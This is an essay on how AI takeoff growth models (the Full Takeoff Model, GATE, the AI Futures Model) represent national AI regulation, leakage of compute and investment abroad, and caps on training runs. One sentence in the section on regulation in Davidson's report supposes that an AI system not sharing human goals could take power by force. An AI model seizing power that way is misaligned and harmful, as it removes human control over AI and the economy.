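# National AI regulation in growth models that treat the world as one economy

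## Takeoff models and one country's rules

Takeoff models are quantitative models of how fast AI capabilities and the economy grow as AI automates more human work. Researchers use them to estimate how long the step from partly capable to fully capable AI might take, and how a tax, a subsidy or a safety rule would change that. Two detailed examples are the Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson built for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and described in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says about AI Takeoff Speeds* (2023), and *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Both treat the world as one economy, with a single output, a single stock of computing power and no countries.

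GATE does not model separate countries, so it cannot simulate a rule that applies in only one of them. Its online playground lets users change the assumptions and see the simulated result. Among the policies that Epoch AI suggests trying are caps on large training runs, the long computations through which an AI system acquires its abilities. Suppose a user wants to know what would happen if the United States alone forbade training runs more than twenty times as large as the largest of early 2025. GATE models only the largest training run in the world, so the cap would limit every developer on Earth, as a global treaty with perfect compliance would.

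### What a takeoff model computes

The calculation starts with companies' spending on chips and data centres, which adds to the stock of computing power, and on research, which improves chips and algorithms. Better chips perform more operations per dollar, while better algorithms get more out of each operation. In Davidson's illustration, one operation spent on training with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. Takeoff models depend mainly on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. The more effective compute goes into training a system, the larger the share of tasks it can perform. The remaining computing power runs copies of the system, which perform those tasks.

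Automation then raises output. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and roughly half of it pays for human labour. By Davidson's rough arithmetic, AI that took over a fifth of that work would add around $10 trillion a year. Some of the extra output is reinvested in chips and research, so the next round begins with a larger budget. The Full Takeoff Model also has a shorter loop, in which AI takes over part of the research on chips and algorithms.

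These loops have a large effect on the results. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, the step from AI that can take over a fifth of cognitive tasks to AI that can take over every one of them lasted about 12 years when only human investment drove progress, and about 5 years once he added AI's own contribution. His forecasts date from 2023, but the gap between the two numbers matters more here than the forecasts. The loop amplifies any change in its inputs, including one caused by regulation.

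Both models use semi-endogenous growth theory to estimate how much progress a dollar of research buys. In this theory, research drives technical progress, but each advance takes more research than the one before. Suppose the first doubling of chip efficiency takes 1,000 researcher-years and each later doubling takes a fifth more than the last. A research workforce of constant size would then need longer for each doubling. To keep the doublings evenly spaced, the workforce would have to grow by a fifth each time. Epoch AI takes its version from a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones and adds physical limits on progress.

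This set-up has one level of chip efficiency and one of algorithmic efficiency for the whole world, so a discovery made anywhere is available everywhere at once. In GATE, the input to research is money, because Epoch AI chose not to track human and AI researchers separately. The model therefore has no researchers who could move to another country.

A modeller sets some of a model's numbers, called parameters, by hand. GATE's default for initial yearly spending on computing power is $200 billion, which Epoch AI loosely estimated from what the major AI firms spent in 2024. Epoch AI also assumes that 30% of the computing stock wears out each year. Some parameters are little better than guesses. The effective compute needed to train AI that could automate every task has a default of 10^36.5 operations and a plausible range from 10^33 to 10^41. A modeller adds regulation in the same way, by setting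 a limit on training runs or a tax on hardware. Epoch AI therefore describes the outputs as conditional forecasts, which hold only if the assumptions do, and considers the model more useful for the broad shape of events than for exact quantities.

Takeoff models must also specify how much the world invests. In the Full Takeoff Model, Davidson makes assumptions about how fast human investment rises. GATE instead uses a social planner, an imagined single decision-maker who allocates the whole economy's resources to maximise welfare, defined as a representative household's consumption over time. Economists often use a planner to avoid guessing how markets are organised. Epoch AI acknowledges that this approach leaves out strategic behaviour among AI firms, such as holding back a capability or releasing it early. The approach also leaves out competition between governments, because a planner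 in charge of the whole world has no rival to lose business to and nowhere else to move it.

### Unilateral rules and the leakage rate

A unilateral rule is one that a single jurisdiction, such as a country, a state within a federation or a bloc like the European Union, adopts while others keep their own policy. The rule's global effect depends on what happens outside that jurisdiction. Climate economists have studied this problem for longer than anyone in AI policy, because a carbon price in one country can push factories into another. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the United Nations' scientific panel on climate change, defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction inside them. The same ratio works for AI, where the leakage rate is the share of activity lost in the regulating jurisdiction that reappears elsewhere.

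Suppose that without a new rule in country A, companies there would spend $100 billion on computing power next year, and companies in the rest of the world would also spend $100 billion. With the rule, spending is $60 billion in country A and $110 billion elsewhere. The rule lowers spending in country A by $40 billion and raises it abroad by $10 billion, so the leakage rate is 10/40, or 0.25. World spending is $30 billion lower than it would have been.

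The comparison has to be with what would have happened without the rule. If the rest of the world had spent $80 billion the year before, a before-and-after count would show a rise of $30 billion and give a rate of 0.75, although $20 billion of that rise was coming anyway. *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse*, a brief from the American research institute Resources for the Future, lists growing demand in other regions among the reasons production can shift even without a policy. This mistake is easy to make with AI because spending has grown so quickly.

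Holding country A's loss at $40 billion, the rest of the world can react in five ways:

| What happens elsewhere | Change in spending elsewhere | Leakage rate | Change in world spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity falls too | −10 | −0.25 | −50 |
| Nothing changes | 0 | 0 | −40 |
| Part of the loss reappears | +10 | 0.25 | −30 |
| All of the loss reappears | +40 | 1 | 0 |
| Activity grows by more than the loss | +50 | 1.25 | +10 |

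Entering the rule in a one-economy model gives a result outside this table. Spending drops to $60 billion in both halves of the world, so the total falls by $80 billion and the implied leakage rate is −1. The modeller could instead lower world spending by only country A's loss of $40 billion, but that assumes a leakage rate of 0. Either way, the modeller has picked a leakage rate, probably without meaning to, and it isn't in the list of parameters.

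The negative rate is the least intuitive of the five. Fullerton, Karney and Baylis (2011), in *Negative Leakage*, showed how it can arise in a simple model of two regions, each making one good from carbon and capital. Total capital is fixed but can move between the regions. A carbon tax in one region makes its good more expensive, so consumers buy more of the other region's good, which raises emissions there. But firms in the taxed region also replace carbon with capital, for example by building wind turbines. This draws capital from the other region, which reduces output and emissions there. The sign of the leakage rate depends on whether consumers switch goods more easily than firms switch away from carbon. When consumers are reluctant to switch, a 10% rise in the tax changes emissions in the untaxed region by between +1%, if firms cannot replace carbon, and −4%, if they can replace it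 easily.

An AI counterpart would be a testing requirement so demanding that developers in country A hired safety engineers and rented computing power away from their foreign competitors. This seems possible, but only if developers in country A stay and comply and the resources they need are scarce worldwide.

At the other end is a rate above 1, which in *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) means that more than a ton of carbon dioxide appears abroad for every ton cut at home, so the policy increases the harm it was meant to reduce. A rate slightly below 1 may be little better politically. Resources for the Future gives the example of a country that cuts 100 tons while 95 reappear elsewhere, a net cut of 5 tons that few policymakers would find attractive.

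How much a leakage rate matters for AI depends on the rule's purpose. A rule with a leakage rate of 0.95 does almost nothing to slow the most capable systems worldwide, but it may fully achieve a government's aim if that aim is to spare its own residents the noise and power demand of data centres.

The leakage rate also depends on what one counts. Resources for the Future distinguishes leakage of emissions from leakage of production or investment, and warns that factories can move without any rise in emissions if the new ones are clean enough. In AI, a dollar that moves to a country with more expensive electricity or older chips buys less computing power than it did at home, so the leakage rate can be higher for spending than for computing power.

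### How activity moves, and what else changes abroad

Activity can move as investment, computing power or people. Investment moves when a company builds a planned data centre or laboratory in another country, or when investors back a foreign developer instead of a domestic one. Existing operations need not relocate. Much of this movement is hard to see because it consists of projects that were never built in the home country.

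A developer can rent data centres abroad without moving its headquarters or staff. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that, without coordination between jurisdictions, mobile firms may respond to AI taxes by shifting where they train and run their models. Moving training abroad helps a developer avoid a rule only if the rule applies where the model is trained, rather than where the product is sold.

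Prices can also shift computing power without any company relocating. The IPCC describes this mechanism for fuel, where lower demand in countries with climate policies brings down the world price and other countries burn more. The same could happen with chips. If chip factories are selling everything they make, the chips that country A's companies stop buying become cheaper, or available sooner, for other buyers. GATE includes part of this mechanism, because the cost of adding computing power rises steeply with the speed of expansion. But the model has only one buyer, so it can't represent chips shifting from one buyer to another.

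Researchers may move abroad because capital does, or because a rule forbids their work. Opponents of AI regulation often cite the flight of talent and capital together. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) critiques their case and disputes the premise that safety oversight slows developers prohibitively. One of its counterexamples is China, which has required security assessments of generative AI before deployment since July 2023. If oversight burdens developers little, they have little reason to leave, and the loss at home, which is the denominator of the leakage rate, is small.

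These movements take different amounts of time. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a review of research on carbon markets, notes that leakage can occur over the short or long term. Renting foreign computing power could take weeks if any is available. A chip factory takes roughly two years from the start of construction to production, by the estimates Epoch AI uses for GATE. The leakage rate in the first year after a rule may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in the fifth.

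Two other effects change activity abroad even if no company, chip or person moves. One is the knowledge spillover, progress in one country that comes from research done in another. It can push the leakage rate in either direction. If researchers in country A publish less, foreign developers have fewer findings to build on and slow down too. But a cap on training runs also gives developers in country A a reason to find algorithms that need less computing power, and once those algorithms spread, developers without a cap can use them in larger runs. Fullerton and colleagues cite a climate version of this, in which a carbon tax prompts research into cleaner technology that unregulated firms then adopt, especially where patents protect it poorly. That spread helps reduce emissions, but the equivalent spread of better algorithms would work against a government trying to slow AI. GATE has an optional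 component for research that benefits competitors who did not pay for it, but its effect is to reduce research investment in the world as a whole.

The other effect is the response of foreign governments. A rule in one country can make it easier for others to adopt their own. Fullerton and colleagues cite earlier work in which a cut in one region's emissions raises incomes in the other, which then chooses a stricter pollution tax. Governments can also try to attract the business that a rule drives out. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), a proposal for tradable limits on AI computation, notes that many countries regard AI as critical to economic growth and national security. A government with that view might respond to a neighbour's cap with subsidies. Any observed leakage rate includes the effects of what foreign governments did at the time, so a low rate from a period when they did nothing is a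 poor guide to a period when they are competing to lead in AI.

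## The Full Takeoff Model and the AI Futures Model

Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model to estimate how many years would separate AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks from AI that could readily automate all of them. He weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020. He used "readily" to mean that organisations could profitably rearrange their work around the AI within a year, and "automate" to mean that the world also had enough computing power to replace everyone doing the task. These definitions do not depend on where the AI is or who owns it.

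Davidson split the problem into a distance and a speed. The distance is the extra effective compute that a developer needs to go from a system that can do 20% of tasks to one that can do them all. He put it at a factor of 10,000 but thought anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million was possible, because different kinds of evidence led to very different estimates. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, took about 300 times as much computation to train as its predecessor, GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more such increases would cover the distance, which gives a factor of roughly 100,000. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence in humans and animals suggested a factor closer to 100.

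For the endpoint, he drew on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, which used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI with human abilities. His best guess was 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms, which puts the 20% system at 10^32.

### From spending to automation

Epoch AI coded the model and set out its mathematics in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*. The model is built around three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. A production function is a formula that calculates output from inputs. All three use the same kinds of input: machinery and other capital, human labour, effective compute, the share of tasks that AI can do, and total factor productivity, a multiplier for how much an economy gets out of its other inputs. The modeller supplies the future paths of labour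 and total factor productivity, and the simulation calculates the rest.

At each step, the model uses the effective compute in the largest training run to determine the share of tasks that AI can perform. It then splits the world's capital, workers and computing power among the three activities. Their output determines the amount of capital, the number of chips, and the efficiency of hardware and software at the start of the next step.

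All three functions have a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form, in which one parameter controls how far plenty of one task can make up for scarcity of another. Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks. If workers move to the other half and do twice as much of each task, and AI at least keeps pace on its own half, output at least doubles. Even if AI did unlimited amounts of its tasks, the tasks left to people would limit the total gain to eightfold with the parameter value Davidson chose. With that value, automating a share *a* of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − a) and at most 1/(1 − a)^3. For 20% of tasks, that is between 1.25 and 1.95.

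Davidson limited the gains further by assuming that some tasks need machinery that neither people nor AI can replace. His "wild guess" was that unlimited AI with no additional machinery would raise output about sixfold and the pace of hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the scarce input is computing power for experiments.

Workers form a single pool in these formulas. When AI takes over a task, the people who did it immediately switch to the remaining tasks. Davidson lists this lack of delay among the model's limitations.

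### The largest training run

The speed is how fast effective compute in the largest training run grows. Davidson writes that quantity as a product:

effective compute in the largest run = software × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Because the three terms multiply, their growth rates add. The last term is itself a product, which he spells out in an appendix to *Takeoff speeds report*, the full text behind his summary:

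dollars spent = world output × share of output spent on computing power × share of computing power in the largest run

The coded version is slightly more complicated, because the world keeps the chips it bought in earlier years.

Each time cumulative research (all the research effort to date) doubles, software efficiency doubles *r* times. Davidson estimated r = 1.25, so a doubling of cumulative research makes algorithms 2^1.25, or about 2.4, times as efficient. Progress still gets harder, since each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r), or about 1.7, times as much research as the one before. For hardware he estimated r = 5.2, so each doubling of operations per dollar takes only 14% more research than the last. He let both values fall towards zero as technology approaches physical limits.

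Once AI does the research itself, better software adds researchers, because the same chips can run more copies of the AI. If r is above 1, each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles this workforce, so the next doubling comes sooner unless something else runs short. If r is below 1, the process slows down. Davidson thought acceleration was more likely than not, although an r of 1.25 is not far above 1 and he called the estimate of research spending behind it shaky.

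The rest of the calculation depends on how fast people increase their spending. Davidson assumed that this would speed up at a moment he called "wake up", when AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks and governments, technology companies and militaries grasped its potential. These were his central guesses for what would follow:

| Component | Growth per year after "wake up" | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
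| Worldwide spending on computing power | 22% | Chip industry growth, wartime munitions, time to build a chip factory |
| Share of computing power in the largest run | About 75%, until it reaches a cap | Growth of training runs in the 2010s, slowed by engineering difficulties |
| Operations per dollar | About 25% at first, rising slowly towards 88% | r = 5.2 and research spending growing 17% |
| Software | 31% | r = 1.25 and research spending growing 25% |

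The percentages are continuous rates, so growth of 31% means a doubling every 2.2 years. Davidson's summary gives growth in the share of computing power as both threefold a year and 72%, but these don't quite agree, because a continuous rate of 72% only doubles the share each year.

Some of the evidence for these worldwide rates comes from one country or one company. The 17% rate for hardware research draws on American spending after the Second World War, when defence research grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962 and space research grew 36% a year from a small base. That is evidence of how fast a government expands research when it feels threatened by a rival, a situation that a model of one economy cannot represent. The 22% rate draws partly on the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC, whose revenue grew faster than the industry's. Davidson noted that TSMC could win customers and hire experts from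 its competitors, which the industry as a whole cannot do.

With these guesses, Davidson got a takeoff of about five years. He then ran 10,000 simulations with different parameter values. The median takeoff was about three years, with a tenth of the simulations below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. The median date for AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks was 2043. When he lowered the median training requirement from 10^36 to about 10^31 operations, that date moved to 2033.

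These forecasts reflect what seemed plausible in 2023. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), updating Davidson's model with newer data brings its median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s. AGI is roughly what Davidson meant by AI that can do all cognitive tasks.

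### Where a rule could enter

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced an online playground where anyone can change the model's parameters. No parameter represents a law, so a user who wants to simulate regulation has to do so by changing other parameters.

A tax on chips or a limit on new data centres can be entered most directly as slower growth in spending on computing power. A simple version of Davidson's calculation, which leaves out AI's own contribution, gives a rough estimate of the effect. Developers cross a factor of 10 by using a larger share of the world's computing power in the largest training run. They cross the remaining factor of 1,000 at about 0.4 powers of ten a year, which takes 7.5 years. If a rule halved the annual growth of spending from 22% to 11%, the pace would fall to about 0.35 powers of ten a year and the crossing would take 8.5 years.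 The delay is only a year because software and hardware keep improving.

A cap on training runs would affect the share of computing power used in the largest run. If that share is frozen in the same simple version, developers must cross the whole factor of 10,000 at 0.4 powers of ten a year, which takes ten years instead of 7.5. Davidson thought the share could realistically rise to about 10% of a year's worldwide computing capacity, for example if one developer used 30% of the world's chips for four months. Like the cap in GATE, his parameter describes the largest run anywhere in the world, so freezing it to represent an American rule also freezes the largest run in China.

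A cap on the size of training runs could backfire if it later lapsed. Davidson pointed out that if runs are still small when AI becomes capable, there is more room for a sudden jump. He imagined one big actor buying most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and making the largest run a hundred times larger. Letting runs grow early would use up that room, but he added that it might also bring "wake up" forward and leave less time for safety research. With several countries, the jump could happen even while the cap is in force, because the big actor could be somewhere the cap never applied.

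Compulsory testing before release would delay the use of capable AI systems. Davidson assumed no such lag, so a user would have to change the model or approximate the delay by raising the computation required for each level of automation. He expected the real lag to be small in AI research and chip production, which don't serve the public directly and therefore face fewer regulations and less distrust from customers. If he is right, a testing rule for consumer products would slow growth in the economy and in the money available for chips, while AI research carried on. Because each activity in the model has one level of automation for the whole world, a delay in Europe would also delay automation in Japanese hospitals.

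Another parameter could represent a rule against using AI to do AI research. Davidson assumed that, after "wake up", the share of the world's computing power running AI software researchers would rise quickly to a ceiling of about 20%. Lowering that ceiling would weaken the loop in which AI speeds up its own development, but again it would do so for every developer.

Raising the computation requirement to represent stricter rules can bring the investment boom forward. Davidson derived the whole curve linking computation to automation from the requirement for doing all tasks and the distance from 20% of tasks to 100%. He set the distance from about 1% to 20% at half that distance. Suppose a user represents strict rules on only the most capable systems by raising the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 10^39 operations, while keeping the requirement for 20% of tasks at 10^32. The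 distance from 20% to 100% grows from four powers of ten to seven, so the distance from 1% to 20% grows from two to three and a half. AI that can do 1% of tasks now needs 10^28.5 operations instead of 10^30, so investors notice AI's potential sooner and the boom starts earlier. This result comes entirely from the shape of the curve, and nothing about regulation justifies it.

Real rules also change several things at once. For example, a company that faces a cap on training may spend less on chips and more on algorithms. Davidson assumed in his 10,000 simulations that investment in different parts of AI would tend to rise and fall together, but someone who changes one parameter by hand leaves the others unchanged. The result is only a rough guide to how the world would respond to a law.

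Even a perfect translation would probably matter less than other uncertainties. When Davidson tested which parameters most affected the length of takeoff, the training requirement came first, the distance from 20% second, and how badly research suffers when more people do it in parallel third. The growth of spending was not among the seven parameters he listed. Within the ranges he tested, choosing between two plausible guesses about the technology therefore changes the result more than varying the parameters a government could most easily influence. However, a rule could cut spending by more than those ranges allow.

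### Regulation and rivals in Davidson's report

Davidson discusses regulation mostly as a reason that reality might depart from the model. He distinguishes how fast AI's capabilities grow from how fast AI changes the world, which could be much slower if regulation kept capable systems out of most of the economy for decades. He suggests that, at the extreme, rules might stop AI from having any economic impact until a system that did not share human goals took power by force.

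After running the simulations, he lengthened the typical takeoff by about 30%, mainly to allow for delays in deploying AI, reallocating workers and gathering data. The adjustment included ordinary testing, but not the possibility that people would make an unusually large effort to slow down out of fear of catastrophe, such as a delay of more than six months. His final estimates therefore cannot show what a moratorium would achieve.

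Davidson lists as a limitation that the model leaves out the incentives of those who invest in AI, and he calls the investment assumptions it uses instead "hacky". Investment speeds up when AI reaches a threshold, whatever anyone else is doing. The model therefore cannot represent a government raising its spending because a rival has pulled ahead, or a company cancelling a project because a new law makes it unprofitable.

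Rivals do appear in his conclusions. A faster takeoff leaves less time for progress to spread around the world, so fewer developers would matter and one of them would have a better chance of gaining a decisive advantage. He also expects competition to limit delays in strategically important fields. The first conclusion can be drawn from the model's results, but the second cannot, because the model has no competitors who could affect the pace of AI.

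Leaving out countries is easier to defend for Davidson's purpose than for simulating national rules. He wanted to know when AI would reach a certain level anywhere in the world, and total investment may be easier to predict than its distribution. He also thought that, after "wake up", the world's computing power would depend on how fast factories could make chips, because buyers would be willing to pay for all of them.

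Davidson's assumption about the chip market conflicts with representing a national rule as lower spending growth. If buyers are waiting for every chip, the chips that one country gives up go to others, and the leakage rate for computing power is close to 1. But lower spending growth in the model leaves every country with fewer chips, which implies a negative leakage rate.

### The AI Futures Model

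The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, released its own model in December 2025. The group kept Davidson's idea of effective compute but estimated the amount required from AI's performance on programming tests, which it argued was now better evidence than comparisons with the brain. It used the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The group extended the trend in time horizons and guessed how long a horizon would correspond to full automation of programming.

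Davidson simulates the world's spending, whereas the AI Futures Project describes the milestones and bottlenecks of an "AGI project", a developer with its own programmers, researchers and computing power. The AI Futures Model's calculation has three stages.

The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the project's entire programming staff. The model estimates its arrival date by extending METR's time-horizon trend and adjusting the result for several factors. Growth in computing power and staff may slow, AI may speed up its own development, and each doubling of the time horizon may become easier than the last.

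In the second stage, AI improves at what the modellers call research taste, the ability to choose promising directions, select experiments and learn from the results. The stage ends when an AI matches the best human researcher and can do all of the project's software research. How long this takes depends on how good the AI's taste already is, how quickly it improves, and how much automated programming speeds up research. That speedup is limited because experiments still need computing power, even if the AI writes code instantly.

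The third stage covers AI improving itself until it reaches superintelligence. The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as a system whose lead over the best humans, on virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. Progress accelerates if AI's research taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. This resembles the condition on r in Davidson's model, except that the acceleration comes from better researchers rather than more of them. If taste improves too slowly, the acceleration fades and further progress requires more computing power. The simulations range from a takeoff of a few months to this slower outcome.

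Like Davidson, the modellers adjusted the results by judgement. With Eli Lifland's parameters, the model gave a median timeline of late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032, mainly because of possible mistakes in the model and shortages of data. He also raised the probability that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within three years from 43% to 60%, partly because the model omits AI's effects on hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he did not trust the model very much for timelines, and trusted it even less for takeoff, but that he trusted no other single method more. Only some of the parameters are based on data, and the others are intuitive guesses that users can change online.

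The drivers described in the three stages do not include a competitor's progress or a government's decision. The AI Futures Project gives limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy as examples of why an AI project's inputs might grow more slowly. A user could represent a rule as another such limit, for instance by slowing the growth of the project's computing power. Without that change, the dates are best read as conditional on the project going as fast as its resources and ideas allow. They do not account for a company holding back a finished system for safety testing, a court order, or a government taking control of a laboratory, nor for reasons to go faster than planned, such as a government subsidy granted because a foreign competitor is catching up.

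### One world budget and one leading project

A national rule fits the AI Futures Model better than the Full Takeoff Model in one respect. A project has a location, so an American rule can slow an American project without slowing the rest of the world. But the AI Futures Model leaves out the rest of the world, so if the project is the leader, its delay looks like a delay to the frontier, the most capable AI in existence. The model also can't represent a rule that binds a developer in second or third place.

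Suppose the leading project's effective compute grows tenfold every year, and superintelligence needs a thousand times the project's current level. The project would get there in three years. If a rule in its home country slows its growth to tenfold every two years, it would need six. A model that follows only this project would show a three-year delay. But if a rival abroad is one year behind and still growing tenfold every year, it overtakes the leader after two years and reaches superintelligence after four. The rule then delays superintelligence by one year and changes which country gets there first.

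The delay depends on how far behind the rival is. A rival four years behind would need seven years, so the slowed leader would still arrive first and the rule would cause the full three-year delay. The rival may also be slower than it looks if it relies on copying the leader's methods. A model of one project includes neither the length of the lead nor the value of copying, and a model with one world budget has no leader to copy. The Full Takeoff Model would also show the three-year delay if the rule slowed effective compute in the largest run worldwide to the same pace, but only because the rule would then slow the rival too.

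The AI Futures Model also projects the progress of a single developer from a trend that covers several. METR's trend includes models from companies that have held the record at different times, so extending it gives the progress of whichever company is ahead. A rule that slowed only today's leader might therefore barely change the trend, because another company could set the next record. A user who slows the project in the model assumes that no other company would take the lead.

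A tax on data centres works through investment and economic growth, which the Full Takeoff Model covers and the AI Futures Model mostly leaves out. A requirement that developers test a system before using it for their own research affects work inside a laboratory, which the AI Futures Model represents in more detail. In both cases, the effect on the frontier also depends on what developers not subject to the rule do, which the user has to get from another source.

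## GATE and its cap on training runs

In the Full Takeoff Model, users have to guess how a rule would affect investment and enter that guess, whereas GATE calculates the effect. Its planner recalculates spending across the whole economy whenever the user changes an assumption, so a limit on training can also reduce spending on the chips and research that training would have made worthwhile. This makes GATE better suited to testing rules, provided that the rules apply everywhere.

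### Three modules and one planner

Epoch AI divides GATE into three modules, which cover AI development, automation and the wider economy. The development module converts money into effective compute. Better software makes every installed chip more useful, while better hardware improves only the chips bought afterwards. Supply chain bottlenecks make chips more expensive when people buy them quickly. With the default settings, a year's purchases cost 3.75 times as much as they would without bottlenecks if they equal half of the world's existing computing power, and ten times as much if they equal all of it.

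The automation module converts effective compute into work. The share of tasks that AI can do stays at its starting level until training compute passes a threshold. Above that, each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of percentage points, until AI can do every task. Developers can also make a system more capable by using more compute to run it, for instance by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and keeping the best. By default, using 100 times more compute to run a system makes up for using 10 times less to train it. This substitution is capped at 100,000 times more compute for running, which makes up for about 316 times less for training.

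The macroeconomic module combines the work of people and AI with buildings, machines and other capital. It calculates gross world product, the total output of the world economy, which starts at $110 trillion a year.

Each year, the planner divides gross world product among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research. It also divides the world's effective compute between training AI and running it. Its goal is to make this sum over all future years as large as possible:

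∫ e^(−(β − g)t) × (c^(1 − η) − 1)/(1 − η) dt

Here c is consumption per person, g is population growth (0.25% a year) and β discounts the future at 5% a year. The last parameter, η, is 1.45 and determines how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The planner values only consumption, so it has no reason to slow AI down for safety, and a cap that forces it to change its plan can only lower the total. GATE can estimate the losses from a cap, but a user who wants to know whether the cap is worthwhile has to estimate the benefits separately.

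No simple formula gives the best plan, so the program starts with a guess and improves it in small steps until further changes stop helping. It optimises five free choices a year over about 160 years, or about 800 numbers, and displays the first 80 years. Unless the user adds uncertainty, the planner knows in advance how much computation each task will require, so it can respond to a cap long before reaching it.

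### Caps, taxes and the research wedge

Epoch AI suggests simulating taxes on hardware, taxes or subsidies for research, and caps on large training runs "to mimic regulatory constraints". Only the research policies have their own parameter, the R&D wedge. Neither the paper nor Epoch AI's current documentation gives a default or an equation for a cap or a hardware tax, so the result depends on how the user adds the rule to the model.

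The main decision in setting a cap is what to count. GATE measures training in effective compute, but a law could more easily count actual operations, which don't depend on estimates of how good an algorithm is. The gap between the two measures grows as software improves, and by default GATE allows software to become up to 10,000 times as efficient as at the start of 2025. GATE also treats all training as one continuous run. Once that run reaches a cap on its total, better software cannot add anything to it, whereas a real developer could use better algorithms to train a new system from scratch and stay within a legal limit on operations.

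A government that collects a 25% tax on $100 billion of chips has $25 billion to spend or give back. If a user represents the tax by making chips more expensive to produce, that $25 billion disappears from the simulated economy, and the tax looks more harmful than it is.

GATE's steep costs of expansion also limit how much a worldwide tax can reduce purchases of computing power. Suppose that, without a tax, the planner would buy as much computing power in a year as the world already has. If it values computing power as highly as before, a 25% tax reduces its purchases by only about 11%, and a 100% tax by about 31%, because buying slightly less makes the remaining chips much cheaper.

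GATE can optionally model how companies invest too little in research because it also benefits their competitors. The R&D wedge, ξ, controls this component. Epoch AI's default for ξ is 8, within a range from 2 to 20. According to the paper, the program first finds the best plan for a planner who underestimates the returns to research. It then simulates the economy with that plan and the true returns, which the planner never learns.

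Research spending has a weak effect on progress in GATE, which limits what a research tax can do. Cutting spending on software research to an eighth would initially lower the growth of software efficiency only from 70% to about 52% a year. The effect of the wedge ξ is harder to work out because the published descriptions are inconsistent. The formula in the paper and the documentation divides research spending by ξ inside a term with a negative exponent. At the default settings, this raises the apparent return to extra research about sixfold, but according to the text the return should fall. The formula is probably wrong. The documentation also describes ξ as lowering the true returns to research, which contradicts the paper's account of the method. These inconsistencies make ξ a poor substitute for a particular tax rate. ξ also applies equally to hardware and software research, so it can't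 represent a subsidy for only one of them.

### What the planner does under a cap

Neither the paper nor Epoch AI's announcement of GATE reports a simulation with a cap on training runs. In the announcement's simulations, which have no cap, investment in computing power may exceed 10% of world output, about fifty times its level when Epoch AI released the model. Most of this spending comes before AI produces much, because the planner expects enormous returns from automating the remaining tasks. During automation, the economy grows at 2 to 20 times its recent average rate of about 3% a year.

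GATE's default results are a poor baseline for measuring the effect of a rule. The planner immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic, and the model's estimate of actual spending on computing power in 2024 is $200 billion. If a cap halved the simulated investment, most of the apparent loss would be investment that nobody was going to make.

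GATE's equations still make it possible to calculate how much automation a cap allows. By default, AI can do 10% of tasks at the start. The share begins to rise when training compute, multiplied by the 316 that extra running can contribute, reaches about 10^30.5 effective operations. It reaches 100% at 10^36.5. The table gives the consequences for four permanent caps on effective compute:

| Cap on the largest run | Tasks AI can do without extra running compute | Tasks AI can do at all | Largest possible increase in labour input |
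|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 10% | 10% | 1.3-fold |
| 10^30 | 10% | 39% | 3.6-fold |
| 10^32 | 32% | 70% | 21-fold |
| 10^34 | 62% | 100% | No limit |

The last column compares an economy with no AI to one with unlimited AI for every task that AI can do. It assumes that people move freely to the remaining tasks. Labour input then rises by a factor of up to 1/(1 − a)^2.54, where *a* is the share of tasks that AI can do. The tasks that only people can do limit the gain from the rest, as they do in the Full Takeoff Model.

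A cap of 10^27 operations is twenty times the largest training run of early 2025, which Epoch AI put at 5 × 10^25. With the default settings, it would keep AI at 10% of tasks forever. That result depends on how many effective operations full automation needs, which is very uncertain. If it needed only 10^33, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the same cap would allow AI to do about 22% of tasks. The unit of the cap matters even more. If the cap limited actual operations instead and developers could retrain from scratch, a run of 10^27 operations would be worth 10^31 effective operations once software had become 10,000 times as efficient. That would be enough for AI to do about 55% of tasks at the default requirement.

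With a cap of 10^32 effective operations, the planner trains up to the limit and then stops. All effective compute then goes to running AI, its only other use in GATE. The cap makes this shift happen sooner. In a simulation without one, training compute falls to zero once AI can do every task, according to Epoch AI's documentation.

Some of the extra running compute goes to more copies of the AI on tasks it already does with little compute. The rest lets the AI attempt tasks it has too little training for. A task that needs ten times as much training as the cap allows takes a hundred times as much compute to run. Running compute can make up for missing training only up to a 100,000-fold increase, and 30% of tasks remain out of reach however much compute is used.

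The cap's effect on total spending on chips is less clear. The prospect of full automation motivated much of the planner's early investment, and losing it gives the planner a reason to move money from chips to ordinary capital or consumption. But the harder tasks now need far more computation to run, which makes chips more valuable. A simulation would be needed to find out which effect is larger in a given decade. In the long run, the limit on labour input dominates, because more chips can't do the tasks that only people can do.

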